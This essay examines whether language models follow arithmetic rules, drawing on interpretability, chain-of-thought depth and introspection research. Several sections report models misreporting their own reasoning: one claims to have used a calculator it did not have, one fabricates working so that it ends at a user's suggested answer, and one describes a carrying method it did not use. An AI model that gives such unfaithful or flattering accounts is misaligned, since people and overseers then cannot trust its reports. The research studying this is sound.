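Imagine a woman who has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic suggests that she has misremembered what she means by "plus". Perhaps she has always meant a different function, "quus":

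x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
x quus y = 5, otherwise

If she meant quus, she should have answered 5. All her earlier answers fit quus as well as addition. The number 57 is arbitrary, because there will always be numbers larger than any that a finite person has dealt with, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* notes. The sceptic accepts that 68 plus 57 is 125, but asks what fact about her makes it true that she meant plus.

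Researchers have built something similar to quus. In *Don't Train It, Write It*, Rivadeneira Quintero (2026) had an AI agent write a circuit for addition directly into the weights of two small language models, without training them on sums. In ten separate sessions, the agent produced ten circuits. Each got all 3,000 sums right in a hidden test with numbers of up to 30 digits, although the agent could only run the models on numbers of up to 12 digits. But the agent reported that every circuit can fail when the digits in each of five to eight consecutive columns (depending on the circuit) sum to 9. In random numbers, this happens in a given run of five columns about once in 100,000 times, so the test would easily miss it.

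Kripke's challenge raises the questions of what a model will answer on new sums and what makes those answers right or wrong. The usual replies work better for the first question than for the second.

One reply to Kripke is that the woman meant plus because she would have answered 125 if anyone had asked her earlier. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), who apply Kripke's argument to language models in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, object that her past answers fit a disposition to quus equally well. This objection is weaker for a model, because researchers can copy its weights, give the copy any sum that fits in its context window and see what it outputs.

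Kripke's own objections are harder to answer. Dispositions are finite, since a person would die before finishing a long enough sum, and a model can take in only a limited amount of text. Some are also dispositions to make mistakes. If a model always drops the carry in a certain sum, and its dispositions determine what it means by "+", then dropping the carry is correct. Counting only what the model does when working properly doesn't solve this, because deciding what "properly" means requires already knowing that it is supposed to add.

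If carry slips are random, one could instead take the model's most common answer over many runs, which might well be the true sum. Bie and colleagues' evidence doesn't establish that slips are random across runs, because it concerns slips in different columns, not repeated attempts at the same sum. A model could still go wrong in the same column each time it attempts a given sum.

Looking inside a model can reveal differences that test answers miss, as it did with the agent's circuits, but it can also rule them out. Mohsenvand trained a small model to add by looking at a picture of one column at a time. Each picture contains a possible carry and two digits, any of which may be blank, so there are only 2 × 11 × 11 = 242 possible pictures. The model handled all of them correctly. Conventional code moves the model from column to column and passes nothing between steps except what appears in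 the picture, so the model must add correctly at any length, provided the code and hardware work.

Mohsenvand also proved that this shortcut does not work when each step can read the earlier ones. In that case, for any finite set of tests, some system passes them all but errs on a longer run. We can therefore identify which function a system computes from a finite record if we know enough about what each step can read. But ordinary language models read back their own output, so no list of correct sums could show which function they compute.

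In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) looked for the school rule inside an ordinary open model, Olmo-3-7B. Dalton trained probes that could recover carries from the model's activations as it worked through sums in writing. If the model used those carries as the school rule does, changing a carry from 0 to 1 should change only one digit of the answer. Dalton's most successful method achieved this in only 12.5% of 64 cases, and replacing whole activations never did. The model may store carries in a form that these methods cannot alter cleanly, so the result leaves open whether it adds by carrying.

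We could not tell which outputs were mistakes even from a complete description of the mechanism. Kripke pointed out that whether a machine has broken down depends on the program its designer meant it to run, but nobody specified such a program for a language model's arithmetic.

**Simplicity.** Addition is simpler than quus, but Kripke argued that this does not answer the sceptic, because simplicity can help one choose between hypotheses about a fact and the sceptic denies that there is a fact. There is at least a fact about what a model will compute, and simplicity is a reasonable guide to what that is. "Addition, with a small chance of a slip at each risky column" is much shorter than a list of a model's answers, and it predicts where many of the mistakes fall.

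However, a rule that is simple for people may not be simple for a network. A circuit that tracks a chain of carries through at most seven columns is presumably simpler than one that can track a chain of any length, even though people would find the seven-column limit as arbitrary as Kripke's 57.

Like Fenoglio's argument, the solution that Kripke drew from Wittgenstein bases meaning on a community's shared practice instead of a fact inside the person. To say that someone means addition is to accept them into that practice, because their answers agree with other people's often enough and they can be corrected when they don't. *Machines of Meaning* (2024) similarly holds that linguistic norms come from the social function of language and that rules are models of consistencies in behaviour. A shared practice easily explains why a dropped carry is a mistake, since the person asking for the sum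 uses "+" in the ordinary way.

But the standard then belongs to the user, and it is less clear that the model is party to it. Barman and colleagues argue that a speaker is held to a continuing practice, while a model under test is compared only with a fixed set of answers. That is true of a benchmark, but people also correct models in conversation, and developers train them on sums with known answers. This may not count as taking part in a practice if taking part also requires, for example, being able to challenge other people's answers. Either way, as Barman and colleagues also note, the practice determines which answers are correct but doesn't explain what ability produces them.

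### A slip, or no rule to slip from

As Fodor and Pylyshyn pointed out, errors alone don't show that a system lacks a rule. Chomsky distinguished competence, an underlying capacity, from performance, the use of that capacity on a particular occasion. A tired accountant who forgets a carry has the competence but performs badly. Success can mislead too, and Millière and Buckner describe performance as at best defeasible evidence of competence.

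*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) applies the distinction to language models. It argues that a failure doesn't count against an ability if an equally good explanation of the failure is compatible with the model having that ability. Without some limit, this argument could excuse any failure, so anyone who uses it needs independent evidence that the model has learned the rule.

In many misalignment errors, the model appears to have added the shifted numbers correctly, so the fault lies in how it lined them up. Raju and Netrapalli found the same decline in accuracy with length when the prompt contained an explicit algorithm, which suggests that a model can have the right method and still lose accuracy through accumulated noise. *Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) argued that language models can explain procedures such as comparing decimals but that reliable execution is impossible for them.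 That claim was too strong, at least for addition, because the three current models in Mohsenvand's test, when given room to work through the problems, made no errors in 180 sums of up to 100 digits.

The carry errors are harder to explain as slips, because someone who works from right to left and sometimes forgets to carry has no obvious reason to forget more often after a total of 10 than after a total of 17. A system that estimates whether a column will reach 10 should fail mainly when the total is near 10, as these models did. Gemini 2.5 Pro's erratic results also suggest that it uses several methods rather than one rule with random errors.

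A model may not follow a rule even when the prompt states it. Barman and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B a procedure for addition (add the last digits and the carry, record a digit, repeat) and asked it to write out every step. It got 90 of 100 five-digit sums right, but its steps were correct in only 24 of those 90. At 35 digits, its accuracy was 39%. Barman and colleagues conclude that models have not mastered rules that must be applied repeatedly. The errors in the steps more directly show that a right answer is poor evidence that the model followed the rule.

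A wrong answer can also come from following the wrong rule correctly. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) compared people's and models' errors on ARC, a set of visual puzzles, by writing programs that reproduced them. Programs reproduced 296 of the 575 wrong attempts by Qwen3.5-27B, which suggests that many of them were systematic. Weaker models' errors were easier to tell from people's. Puzzles are very different from sums, but the same approach could identify a model that consistently carries when a column adds up to 9.

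Consistency is another test. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models paired versions of questions about who is in front of whom in a line. With chains of 1,024 steps, GPT-5 answered 76% of the original questions correctly, but its answers to the two versions agreed in only 67% of pairs. A similar test for addition could swap the two numbers, which changes neither the sum nor the carries. A model that applied the rule with random errors would sometimes give different answers to the two versions, but it should be wrong about equally often in either order.

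When the 2025 models were asked for just the answer, their errors clustered at column totals of 9 and 10. This makes it more likely that they used an approximate method than that they followed an exact carrying rule and sometimes failed to execute it. Current models have time to work through the columns, so their rare mistakes in 1,000-digit sums could well be slips. If they are slips in the school method, wrong carries should be about as common after a total of 17 as after a total of 10, but Mohsenvand did not sort the mistakes by type.

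## Immediate answers and written reasoning

The models that added 1,000-digit numbers in Mohsenvand's test worked at length before answering, while Google's researchers had told their models to write only the answer. AI researchers often describe this difference with two terms that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman made popular, System 1 for fast, automatic and intuitive thinking and System 2 for slow, deliberate thinking. *A Survey of Test-Time Compute* (2025) applies "System 1" to models that respond directly and "System 2" to models that write out their reasoning. *From System 1 to System 2* (2025) places OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, two early models trained to reason in writing, in the System 2 category.

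In this proposal, a single forward pass is like intuition, and written reasoning is like deliberately following a rule. Psychologists disagree about how separate intuition and deliberation are even in people, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns against treating them as sharply bounded parts of the mind. Whether the comparison holds depends on what a model can do in a single pass without written reasoning, and on whether writing changes its answers the way deliberation changes a person's.

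### Serial depth

A forward pass performs an enormous number of operations, but most of them run in parallel. Far fewer can form a chain in which each operation needs the result of the one before. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) measure this limit in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They break a network's calculation into simple operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, and define its depth as the number of operations in the longest chain. Adding eight numbers takes seven additions but has a depth of only three, because the additions can be done in three rounds, with four in the first, two in the second and one in the third.

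Their measure, opaque serial depth, is the longest chain between one piece of readable text and the next. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, they calculate that it is at most

11,322 + 20 × log₂T

where T is the number of tokens in the text. At the model's maximum of about 131,000 tokens, this comes to 11,662. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 operations to the chain, since attention combines information from many tokens in parallel.

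Writing lifts the limit because every new token enters the network at the first layer. If a pass reaches a result in its last layer, the earlier layers of that pass cannot use it. Once the model writes the result down, the next pass can start from it. A hundred written tokens therefore allow a chain of steps up to a hundred times as long.

Developers have extended models' reasoning mainly in this way. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth*, which uses a slightly different definition of depth, finds that no open model with written reasoning has a depth above 17,000, and that depth has grown little in recent years. The limit comes from the standard design and doesn't apply to all neural networks. A model that fed its internal state back to its first layer without turning it into text could run a very long chain of computation that nobody could read. Companies don't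 publish the designs of their closed models. Redwood Research considers the public evidence about OpenAI's Astra consistent with a deeper design, though it says the cause of the behaviour it examined is unclear.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that, if widely believed conjectures are right, no shallow calculation can solve some problems, including certain kinds of planning. Addition, however, needs little depth. A column carries if its digits sum to 10 or more, passes on any carry it receives if they sum to 9, and stops a carry if they sum to less. A pair of neighbouring columns also does one of these three things, so columns can be combined into pairs, then fours, then eights. Ten rounds cover 1,024 columns. Engineers build fast adding circuits on this principle, and a network thousands of operations deep is deep enough to use it. Lack of depth is therefore not enough to explain why a model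 gets a long sum wrong without written working. Training has apparently not produced a method that uses the available depth well.

### Column addition on the page

Written working requires a much simpler ability. For 347 + 455, a model can write:

7 + 5 = 12, write 2, carry 1
4 + 5 + 1 = 10, write 0, carry 1
3 + 4 + 1 = 8, write 8
Answer: 802

Unlike a bare answer, which has to begin with the 8, the working begins with the units, so each line depends only on two digits and the carry from the line above. As with Mohsenvand's pictures of single columns, a small set of combinations (10 × 10 × 2 = 200) covers numbers of any length, and a model could memorise them. Picking out the right two digits for each line is still difficult, and it gets harder as the numbers get longer.

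The carry, which Dalton could hardly alter cleanly inside Olmo-3-7B, is now a written digit. If the prompt also states the procedure, the model has an explicit rule to consult. This comes closer to guidance in Quine's sense than anything researchers have found inside a single pass. The model may still not follow the rule, however, since most of Qwen3-32B's right answers in Barman and colleagues' test came with faulty steps.

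*How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models have already worked out an answer internally before they write the steps. The tasks included saying whether a digit occurs an even or an odd number of times in a sequence. Models that had to answer directly did little better than chance. When a model counted in writing, the researchers used a probe to predict its final answer from its internal activity after each digit. The predictions stayed close to chance until the model had counted the last digit, when they became over 90% reliable, so the model seems to have obtained the answer by writing the count. On easier tasks, the activity contained a rough indication of the answer from early on, so some written reasoning may add little. These results don't establish whether the written steps accurately describe how the model reached its answer.

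### Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

Psychologists study the two kinds of thinking with puzzles on which people often make a quick mistake. In one, a colony of bats doubles in size every day and fills a cave after 60 days. Asked when the cave was half full, many people halve 60 and say 30 days. The correct answer is 59 days, because the colony doubles on the last day.

Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023), in *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, gave 150 new puzzles of this sort to ten OpenAI models, and a few each to 455 people. The results for the later models were:

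| | Correct | Tempting wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| People | 38% | 55% |
| GPT-3 (davinci-003) | 5% | 80% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96% | 0% |

The earliest models rarely made the tempting mistake because they mostly failed to make sense of the question. GPT-1, for example, answered "a lot". The later models that did make the mistake were therefore an improvement, and the generation after them largely avoided it.

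The ChatGPT models usually wrote out some working before answering. An earlier version of the study, *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022), reproduces a solution to the bat puzzle in which ChatGPT-3.5 sets up an equation for the population after n days and solves it to get 59. To test whether written working made the difference, Hagendorff and colleagues told GPT-3 to use algebra. The share of its answers that were tempting mistakes fell from 80% to 29%, and the share that were correct rose from 5% to 28%. But other mistakes rose from 15% to 43%, because GPT-3 often chose a poor strategy or carried it out badly.

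They then told the ChatGPT models to give the shortest possible answer without explaining it. ChatGPT-3.5's accuracy did not change significantly, and ChatGPT-4's fell only from 95% to 88%. If written reasoning had served as the models' System 2, preventing it should have brought the old mistakes back. Some did return in ChatGPT-4, which gave the tempting answer 10% of the time, but most did not.

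Hagendorff and colleagues conclude that these models had well-developed intuitions, and they showed that GPT-3 could acquire something similar. After it saw seven solved puzzles about doubling, its accuracy on another rose from 12% to 92%. However, they point out that every puzzle of this type can be solved by subtracting one from the total time. GPT-3 may have learned only that shortcut, and nothing about doubling.

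*How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) repeated classic tests on the latest commercial models and did not find the errors that earlier studies had reported. By then, the models' training data presumably included a lot of writing about these tests. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) found a way to check how meaningful such success is. They took 30 riddles and removed the trick from each. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, because Friday is his horse. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday, so counting the days is enough to explain it.

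Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, solved 84.9% of the real riddles but only 50.7% of the altered ones. In contrast, 100 adults solved 50.5% of the real riddles and 80.5% of the altered ones. Most of the models' mistakes on the altered riddles came from finding a trick where there was none. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to get the altered version wrong. These models answered without extended reasoning, so their answers do resemble quick judgments from learned patterns, though not the ones people make.

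### What longer reasoning changes

In *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026), models' bias did not reliably fall as they reasoned for longer. If written reasoning worked like human deliberation, more of it should also weaken the biases that psychologists associate with fast thinking. The study tested four families of models with reasoning limits of 0, 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens. Its 30 scenarios covered six biases, including anchoring, in which a number someone has just seen pulls their estimate towards it.

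That counts against treating written reasoning as a general cure for bias. But it is a weaker test of the analogy than it seems, because anchoring was the only one of the six biases that the models showed in the same direction as people, so deliberation had no human-like error to correct in the other five.

Written reasoning helps much more on problems that one can work through. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) tested three Qwen3 models on a task that required discovering a hidden rule, with written reasoning switched on and off. Each model had the same weights in both conditions, and the models generally succeeded more often with reasoning on. *The First Impression Problem* (2025) reports an extreme case from DeepSeek-R1. The model was given a competition problem about numbers in different bases, whose answer is 211, and made to complete the words "The answer is:" immediately. It consistently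 gave numbers from 15 to 25. The paper argues that such first guesses can also lead a model to reason for longer than it needs to.

A model that reasons at length may still manage its reasoning poorly. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found that R1 struggled to choose a suitable approach and to monitor its own progress, and proposed the label "System 1.5". This finding covers one early model, and later ones may well do better.

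### What models solve without writing anything

Researchers have also measured how hard a problem can be before a model needs written steps. They use the 50% time horizon, which is how long a person typically takes to solve problems that the model gets right half the time.

In *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, Greenblatt (2025) estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 3.5 minutes on fairly easy mathematics problems, and that the horizon had been doubling every nine months. The human times were Opus 4.5's own estimates of how long a good high-school competitor would need. Greenblatt thought the estimates roughly reasonable but would have preferred to time real people.

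*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (Ward, Gould, Woodruff and co-authors, 2026) covered more ground, with 14 models and 43 sets of tasks, including mathematics, coding and general knowledge. Without written reasoning, GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about three minutes. The horizon of frontier models has doubled about every 373 days since 2019, although the data are compatible with anything from 167 to 691 days. An earlier study of software tasks found a doubling time of 182 days with written reasoning. Ward and colleagues attribute the difference to the period after GPT-4, when most of the gains came from written reasoning.

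The human times in *Estimating no-CoT task-completion time horizons* are a mixture of measurements and estimates by Claude Opus 4.7. In the online discussion of the study, one reader points out that using only measured times barely changes the estimated doubling time but widens its range to between 166 and 1,883 days. Another commenter says that GPT-5.5 cannot reliably count down while replacing multiples of 7 with another word, which most adults could do slowly but correctly. If so, "three minutes" is an average over very uneven abilities. Written reasoning is also hard to prevent in coding tasks, because a model can reason in the code's comments. The main results therefore leave out tasks with long answers, though including them changed the trend little.

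Recall can also look like reasoning. A model that has memorised an answer needs no steps to produce it, however long a person would take. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that some of their questions test factual knowledge. When Greenblatt tried well-known competition problems, Opus 4.5 immediately solved 80% to 90% of them and did no worse on the hard ones than on the easy ones, which strongly suggests it had memorised the answers. He used more obscure problems instead, and accuracy on these fell with difficulty, as expected.

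Randomly generated arithmetic avoids the problem almost completely. In a companion post, *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, he tested models on expressions such as:

(77 − −56) − (−65 − (((−35 × 23) // 30) × −68))

The sign // means division rounded down, and the answer is 2,034. As written, five of the six operations have to be done one after another. When answering immediately, Opus 4.5 solved 46% of problems like this, while GPT-3.5 solved about 7%.

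Opus 4.5's score rose to 60% when the prompt stated the problem ten times, and to a similar level when the prompt included a meaningless count from 1 to 100. Extra prompt tokens give the network room for more parallel calculation but add almost no serial steps. So limited room for parallel calculation, as well as too few serial steps, seems to restrict what models can calculate immediately.

### Steps within a pass and passes within a step

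These results are strong evidence that a single pass can involve a sequence of steps. Claude 3.5 Haiku had already been shown to take two steps in one pass, from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt asked questions that require recalling several facts in order, such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died. Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-step questions and 34% of three-step questions, and no model did much better than chance with four steps. Greenblatt could not fully switch off Gemini's reasoning, so he counted any response with visible reasoning as wrong. Recalling a fact evidently uses a good deal of a network's depth, since four recalls are very few compared with a chain of thousands of operations.

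A model may have learned a famous combination of facts directly, which would let it skip the step between them. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) ruled this out by training models on invented facts. The models could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one without writing out the intermediate step, but they failed to combine two invented ones. Models can therefore take steps inside a forward pass, but unreliably, and their success depends on how they learned the facts.

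In written reasoning, each token comes from another forward pass. When a model writes "7 + 5 = 12", it may well get the 12 from the same kind of partial cues that produce 95 for 36 + 59. Hagendorff and colleagues describe written reasoning as System-1-like steps that combine into something resembling System 2. It can still count as rule-following, because nobody could start to follow a rule if every step needed a further rule. A person who adds in columns also recalls that 7 + 5 is 12, and uses the rule to determine which small sums to do and what to do with the results.

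People also decide when to slow down. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) argues that models do not shift between the two modes on their own. This difference is shrinking, because GPT-5 and Claude Code can adjust how much reasoning a request receives, as Xu and colleagues mention.

The comparison with fast and slow thinking is most useful for describing how much serial work a model can do. It is misleading if "fast" is taken to mean that the model uses no rule and "slow" that it does. The small network that added by rotation applied a general algorithm in a single pass. When GPT-3 was told to use algebra, it often wrote several lines of working that followed no sound method.

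### Calculators and code

Many models can also use a calculator or run a program. To add 347 and 455, the model writes a short command containing the two numbers. Software outside the network executes the command and inserts 802 into the text, which the model reads on its next pass. The network only has to recognise that the question calls for addition, copy the numbers correctly and report the result. It can still make mistakes in these steps, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did when it miscopied results in Google's test.

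In this case we know how the addition works, because engineers designed the processor to follow an exact rule. Whether the *model* follows that rule depends on what counts as part of the model. Redwood Research does not count a computer that a model uses as part of the AI system. On that view, the model is like a clerk with a pocket calculator. We can infer from correct totals that the clerk knows when to add, but not whether the clerk can carry digits by hand.

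A model can also write the school method as a program, with a loop that goes from column to column and a variable that holds the carry. The rule is then fully explicit, and the computer, rather than the model, applies it to numbers of almost any length.

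## Whether models can say how they reached an answer

People who call a judgment intuitive often mean that someone knows the answer without knowing how they reached it. Language models may be in this position too, though they rarely seem to be, because they readily explain their answers when asked. Researchers can compare a model's explanation with the calculation inside it, and for 36 + 59 the two did not match.

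### A carry that did not happen

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the sum of 36 and 59 in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got that, it said it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to make 9. But the circuit they had traced combines a rough estimate with a separate calculation of the last digit. They traced the answer again within this conversation and found the same features, so the different wording of the question had not made the model switch to the carrying method it described.

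A language model may learn to add and learn to describe adding in separate ways. Training on sums strengthens whatever mechanism produces the right digits. The model learns to describe addition from text in which people explain how they worked out sums by carrying digits. Neither kind of learning requires the description to match the mechanism.

"How did you get that?" can also be a request for a justification, as when a teacher asks a pupil to show why an answer is right. The steps the model listed do lead to 95, so its reply is a good justification, though a false account of how the model reached that answer.

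### Real and invented working

The steps a model writes *before* its answer can also be false. Lindsey and colleagues compared three examples from Claude 3.5 Haiku. In the first, the model was asked for the square root of 0.64, and the traced circuit showed that it really did compute the square root of 64. When the researchers suggested various answers in the prompt, the model still got 8 for this step and reached the correct answer, despite some second-guessing.

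In the second example, the model needed the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot calculate directly. It claimed to have used a calculator, though it had none. The researchers found no trace of a calculation and concluded that the model was probably guessing. They call this bullshitting, in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of making up an answer without caring whether it is true. Their method misses much of what happens in a model, so they could not rule out some work it did not detect, such as favouring values near 1 or −1, where cosines most often fall.

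The third example used the same cosine, but the prompt said that the user had worked out the problem by hand and got 4. The last step was to multiply the cosine by 5. The model worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5, and gave the cosine as 0.8 so that its working would end at 4. When the researchers changed the user's answer, the model changed its working to reach the new answer. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 moved the model away from 0.8.

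The model had a reliable method for adding 36 and 59 but misdescribed it, whereas it apparently had no method for computing the cosine. A reader could not tell these cases apart from the text alone, because the explanations all look like ordinary working.

### People who misreport their reasons

People also give false accounts of their own thinking. The best-known evidence comes from *Telling More Than We Can Know*, a 1977 paper by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. In one of their studies, shoppers judged four identical pairs of nylon stockings and preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. No one mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when the experimenters suggested it.

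Nisbett and Wilson argued that people in this situation infer the cause of their judgment from general beliefs about why someone might prefer one pair of stockings, rather than observing it. An onlooker with the same beliefs would give the same reasons. Claude's account of carrying fits this description quite well, since anyone who had learned column addition could have given it without examining the model.

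Hubert Dreyfus thought that experts do something similar when interviewers ask for their rules. They go back to the rules they learned as beginners, which they no longer use. This was his interpretation, and he could not trace the process behind their skill to confirm it. The comparison with Claude is also imperfect, because the experts once followed those rules. There is no evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku ever added by carrying within a single forward pass. It learned the rule from descriptions of how people add.

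The comparison does show that someone can have a good method and still describe it wrongly. An adult who instantly recalls that 6 + 9 is 15, and then claims to have counted up from 9, can still add. But people's reports sometimes draw on a step in the calculation itself. Someone who adds 59 to 36 by adding 60 and taking away 1 has 96 in mind along the way and can say so. Since 2024, researchers have been testing whether models' reports ever draw on the steps that produced their answers.

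### Planting a thought

A model could describe itself correctly just because its training data contained accurate descriptions of language models. To test whether a report depends on a model's internal state, researchers can change that state while keeping the text the same. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this with several Claude models. To get a list of numbers representing a concept such as bread, he recorded a model's activity after the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activity after the same request with other words in place of "bread". He then told the model that researchers could inject thoughts, and added the list to its activity while asking whether it detected an "injected thought".

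With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept, since otherwise it could have inferred the injection from its own output. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. In one failed trial, Lindsey injected "ocean" and the model denied having an injected thought, but added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." When he asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, just 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had noticed the injection.

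Another of his experiments is closer to asking a model how it reached an answer. He inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and then asked about it. Opus 4.1 normally called the word an accident. But when he also added the activity pattern for "bread" to the model's activity from before the word appeared, the model accepted the word as intentional. Its account depended partly on its earlier internal activity, as a true account of how it added 36 and 59 would have to.

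### Noticing something without knowing what

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the injection experiment with 821 concepts on two of the largest open models. Qwen3-235B reported an injection in up to 53.9% of its usable replies, depending on the layer, but named the right concept in at most 13.9%. About three quarters of its wrong guesses were "apple". Wrong guesses typically came about 12 words into the reply, and correct ones came later, apparently because the injected concept took time to influence the wording.

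Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something is unusual without detecting what it is, and then make up the content. They compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's account of people. However, injections can also make Qwen readier to agree to strange suggestions, which may account for some of the detections. With one of the settings that worked well, Qwen reported feeling as though it had hands in 29% of trials, though it agreed more often that it had detected an injected thought.

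Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, question whether the models detect a change to their internal state. They added trials in which they injected nothing but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B, which had detected real injections above chance, often classified these prompts as injections too. When the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a separate answer, neither model could reliably distinguish manipulated prompts from injections. The models may only be detecting that something is odd, whether in the prompt or in their internal state.

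Singh and colleagues also point out that a program could detect many injections by printing "my activations were altered" whenever its activity exceeded some threshold, without representing anything about its own thinking. They reserve "introspection" for systems that do represent their own states. By contrast, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, count detecting an anomaly as introspection if the report depends on an internal change and does not simply translate that change into an answer. This part of the dispute is about what "introspection" means. On either definition, detecting an anomaly would not enable a model to report whether it had carried a 1 in an addition.

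Models can sometimes report where a change occurred, as well as whether one did. Zou and colleagues injected a concept at one of ten positions in a text and asked three models to identify the position. The models' average accuracy ranged from 44% to 66%, against 10% for guessing. But Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, found that this information is very easy to read. They altered one of nine sentences inside OLMo 3 32B and trained a probe to identify which one. The probe was right 37.2% of the time even when the model's weights were still random. Early in the model's training, the probe was right 98.3% of the time, while the model itself did no better than chance. The finished model reached 89.6%. The ability to report such a conspicuous change is therefore weak evidence that a model can report the steps of a calculation.

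### Trained to deny it

Some failures to report an injection seem to come from a habit of denial. In an experiment described in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), researchers removed the internal pattern that makes Gemma 3 27B refuse requests. The model's detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and its false alarm rate rose from 0% to 7.3%. The researchers suspect that models learn to deny having thoughts as part of learning what to refuse.

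Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) got a similar result in *Latent Introspection* just by changing the prompt. A Qwen model with 32 billion weights reported only 0.3% of injections by default, although its middle layers showed clear signs of detecting them. When the prompt included a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, the model reported 39.9%, with almost no increase in false alarms. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers differ in this respect too, since nobody had trained them to deny noticing where the stockings were. A model's denial is therefore weak evidence that it has no access to its internal state.

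### Reporting the causes of an answer

The experiments described so far planted something foreign in the model. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) covers a case more like the sum. The model answers an ordinary test question while the experimenter alters part of the computation, and then has to report what changed. None of eight open models, with up to 15 billion weights, could do this at a useful rate, though larger models might do better. In two of the eight, a probe could tell whether the computation had been altered 95.8% and 75.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so the information was present in the model but did not reach its report.

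Models do somewhat better at reporting tendencies they have learned. In a 2025 experiment by Dillon Plunkett and colleagues, which Singh and colleagues discuss, models learned to make choices using randomly generated weights for different features, and could then report those weights accurately. But they may have been recalling a stored fact about themselves rather than observing a decision as they made it.

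In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) checked such reports from inside the network. The parts that drove the decision and the parts that drove the report overlapped more in models that reported their learned preferences accurately than in models that reported them inaccurately. One could use the same comparison on arithmetic to see whether the parts that produce 95 influence the explanation.

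Models can predict their own answers more easily than they can explain how they reached them. *Looking Inward* (2024) found that models trained to predict their own behaviour in imagined situations predicted it better than other models trained on records of that behaviour. But as Singh and colleagues note, a model could do this by silently working out its answer and describing the result, without learning anything about its method. This advantage does not always appear. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) tested 21 open models on questions such as whether a sentence is grammatical. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a model's stated judgments matched the probabilities it assigned to sentences no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

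Models may have access to only part of their own processing, which would explain why they can report some things and not others. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a search, across a thousand varied prompts, for internal patterns that make a model more likely to output a particular word, now or later. Only a few of these patterns are strongly active at once. Suppressing these patterns left the model able to write fluently, but it struggled with more complex internal reasoning. The rest of its processing seems to be automatic and impossible for it to report. A step such as "6 + 9 ends in 5" could well be part of that automatic processing. If so, the model could offer little except the textbook method as an explanation.

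### Right inside, wrong in the answer

A model's internal state can also contain the right answer when its output is wrong. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) asked seven small open models questions such as whether 5.7 × 10² or 580 is larger. The models were right between 50% and 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and two of them almost always chose the second number. But probes recovered the correct comparison from the same models' activations with at least 93% accuracy.

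It may be too strong to say that the models know the answers. The probes had learned from many labelled examples, while each model saw only one example before answering. After the researchers trained the models on such comparisons, their average accuracy rose from 57% to 92%, so much of the original gap may have come from unfamiliarity with the task. Yuchi and colleagues also did not test whether the models use the information that the probes found. Rubin and colleagues' probe could read some information even from an untrained network, so a successful probe doesn't by itself show that a model knows something. Still, a model that gives the wrong answer to a comparison may contain the right one.

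### Self-knowledge, intuition and understanding

People's inability to say how they reached an answer is a fair sign of intuition, because they can usually report steps they took deliberately. This sign is unreliable for models. Claude 3.5 Haiku described steps it had not taken when adding two numbers. A pocket calculator cannot describe its method either, but nobody calls it intuitive. If Anthropic trained Claude to describe its estimate and its last-digit calculation correctly, it could still add the same way, and there would be the same reason to call its addition intuitive, which is that it answers in one pass from learned patterns.

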